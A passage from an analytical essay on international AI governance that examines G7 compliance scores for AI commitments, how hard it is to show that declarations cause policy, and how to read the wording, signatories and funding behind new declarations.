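China is a harder case for Floridi, who says his argument would fail if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. The declarations that began with China's 2023 Initiative ended within three years in a treaty to found WAICO. However, the treaty is not the kind of rule Floridi wants, because nobody has published any limit on AI that its members accepted. Governments can be legally bound as members of an organisation and still be free to do as they like with AI.

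### What the G7 scores measure

The most systematic records of follow-through come from the G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto. Its *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) graded compliance with 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. Two concerned the use of AI, one to sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt it and the other to use it in energy systems and supply chains. Each scored 88%, compared with an average of 80% for all 20.

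Analysts give each of the seven countries and the EU full marks, half marks or nothing, based on public evidence of what it did after the summit. On AI for small firms, six members got full marks and two, Japan and the United States, got half. The score is (6 × 100 + 2 × 50) ÷ 8 = 87.5%, which the group rounds up. A member gets nothing if analysts search thoroughly and find no evidence, so the method is not always generous.

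Compliance was similar the year before. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) scored compliance with a promise that AI would support equal opportunities at work at 94%, close to the overall average of 92%. Compliance is lower over a longer period. *G7 France* (Scott) puts average compliance with 22 digital technology commitments at 74%, slightly below the G7's general average of 78%.

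These figures suggest that governments keep their AI promises about as well as their other promises. But the AI promises were often easy to keep. A government can "sustain" investment by not cutting it. The leaders' more specific 2025 promise to write a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with minimum standards for the market, scored only 31%. Specific promises do not always fail, however. The G7's 2024 promise to lend Ukraine about $50 billion by the end of that year scored 100%, probably because every member badly wanted it to happen.

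The choice of commitments may also raise the scores. Analysts following the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) choose commitments mainly by importance, but they can also consider whether reliable information is available and whether a government could comply within a year. Vague or very long-term promises are therefore less likely to be graded.

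The scores also allow a rough test of Floridi's theory. G7 leaders made 33 commitments on technology in 2024 and 70 in 2025, and those on AI rose from about 28 to 47, based on the shares Scott gives. If more promises meant less attention to each, compliance should have dropped. Average compliance with the graded digital commitments fell slightly, from 94% for 2024 to about 91% for 2025, but only two commitments were graded for 2024 and six for 2025. Floridi is also mainly concerned with whether anybody still takes declarations seriously, which compliance scores do not measure.

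A change of government had a much clearer effect. Between December 2024 and May 2025, as Trump replaced Biden, the American score on the 2024 commitments fell from 95% to 75%. The United States still got full marks on the commitment about AI at work, which suggests that both administrations could meet it without much effort.

### Why it is hard to show that a declaration caused anything

A government can sign a declaration because it already plans to do what the text describes. It will then comply, even though the declaration changed nothing. Measuring the declaration's effect would require knowing what the government would have done without signing, which nobody can observe.

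G7 members, for example, shared "existing and planned" investments and initiatives to show how they were carrying out their 2025 AI Adoption Roadmap, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*. Canada's contribution included $174 million over three years to help businesses adopt AI. If Canada had planned to spend that money before the summit, the roadmap didn't add to its spending.

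The Toronto researchers have struggled with the same problem. In an older statement of their method, they said that a government that fulfilled a promise by chance had not complied. Under their 2026 manual, chance fulfilment "could constitute compliance", because the group does not require strict proof of cause. The change is understandable, since analysts can find a budget line much more easily than the reason for it. But readers cannot tell from a score of 88% how much governments did because of the summit.

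A burst of activity just before a declaration's deadline is better evidence of its influence than a simple before-and-after comparison. Nine companies published their first safety policies between the Seoul summit in May 2024 and March 2025, the month after the pledge's deadline. At the end of 2025, the total with such policies was still twelve. This pattern is more consistent with the pledge and its deadline pushing companies to act than with all of them doing so anyway.

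Borrowed wording is useful evidence of influence, because two groups of drafters are unlikely to write the same long definition independently. This makes the OECD's influence on the AI Act easier to establish than Bletchley's influence on the Japanese institute. Comparing signatories with non-signatories would also help. If similar companies outside the Seoul commitments published policies at the same rate as those that signed, the pledge probably had little effect.

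A summit's small influences are easy to miss. It may lead a minister to announce an institute six months early, or give an official an argument to use against the finance ministry. Neither effect would show up in a score, and the people involved may not know how much the summit mattered.

### How to read a new declaration

Careful readers start with the earlier drafts, if they can find them, because the changes show what some government would not accept. Verbs deserve particular attention. The Global Governance Program ranks "will" and "commit" as strongly binding politically, and "support", "reaffirm" and "recognize" as weakly binding. The change from "pledge" to "support" in the American texts on AI opportunity weakened the commitment in this way.

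It also helps to count the governments that attended but did not sign. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the military principles. More than two dozen of the countries at the New Delhi summit did not sign its declaration, and hardly anybody has asked them why. The count should exclude governments that did not attend, such as China at the Seoul leaders' session.

Funding and staffing are more reliable signs of a government's commitment than expressions of enthusiasm. In 2024 the American institute had $10 million and around a dozen employees, while the British one had dozens of researchers and a much larger budget, although both governments had endorsed the same declaration. Even simple figures need checking, however, because sources differ on the period Britain's £100 million covers. Araujo and colleagues list it as lasting until 2030, which would mean roughly £15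 million a year, while Chatham House has the government committing it over two years, which would mean £50 million a year.

Finally, a reader should check what else a government did in the month it endorsed a declaration. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, describes the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, where leaders agreed to share data and "impartial evaluations" of AI models. Three days before the summit opened, the American directive cut the other members off from Anthropic's newest models. Their leaders still endorsed the promise to share, but leading AI companies from every G7 country also took part in a working session at the summit, and the other members were already spending public money to reduce their reliance on American technology.
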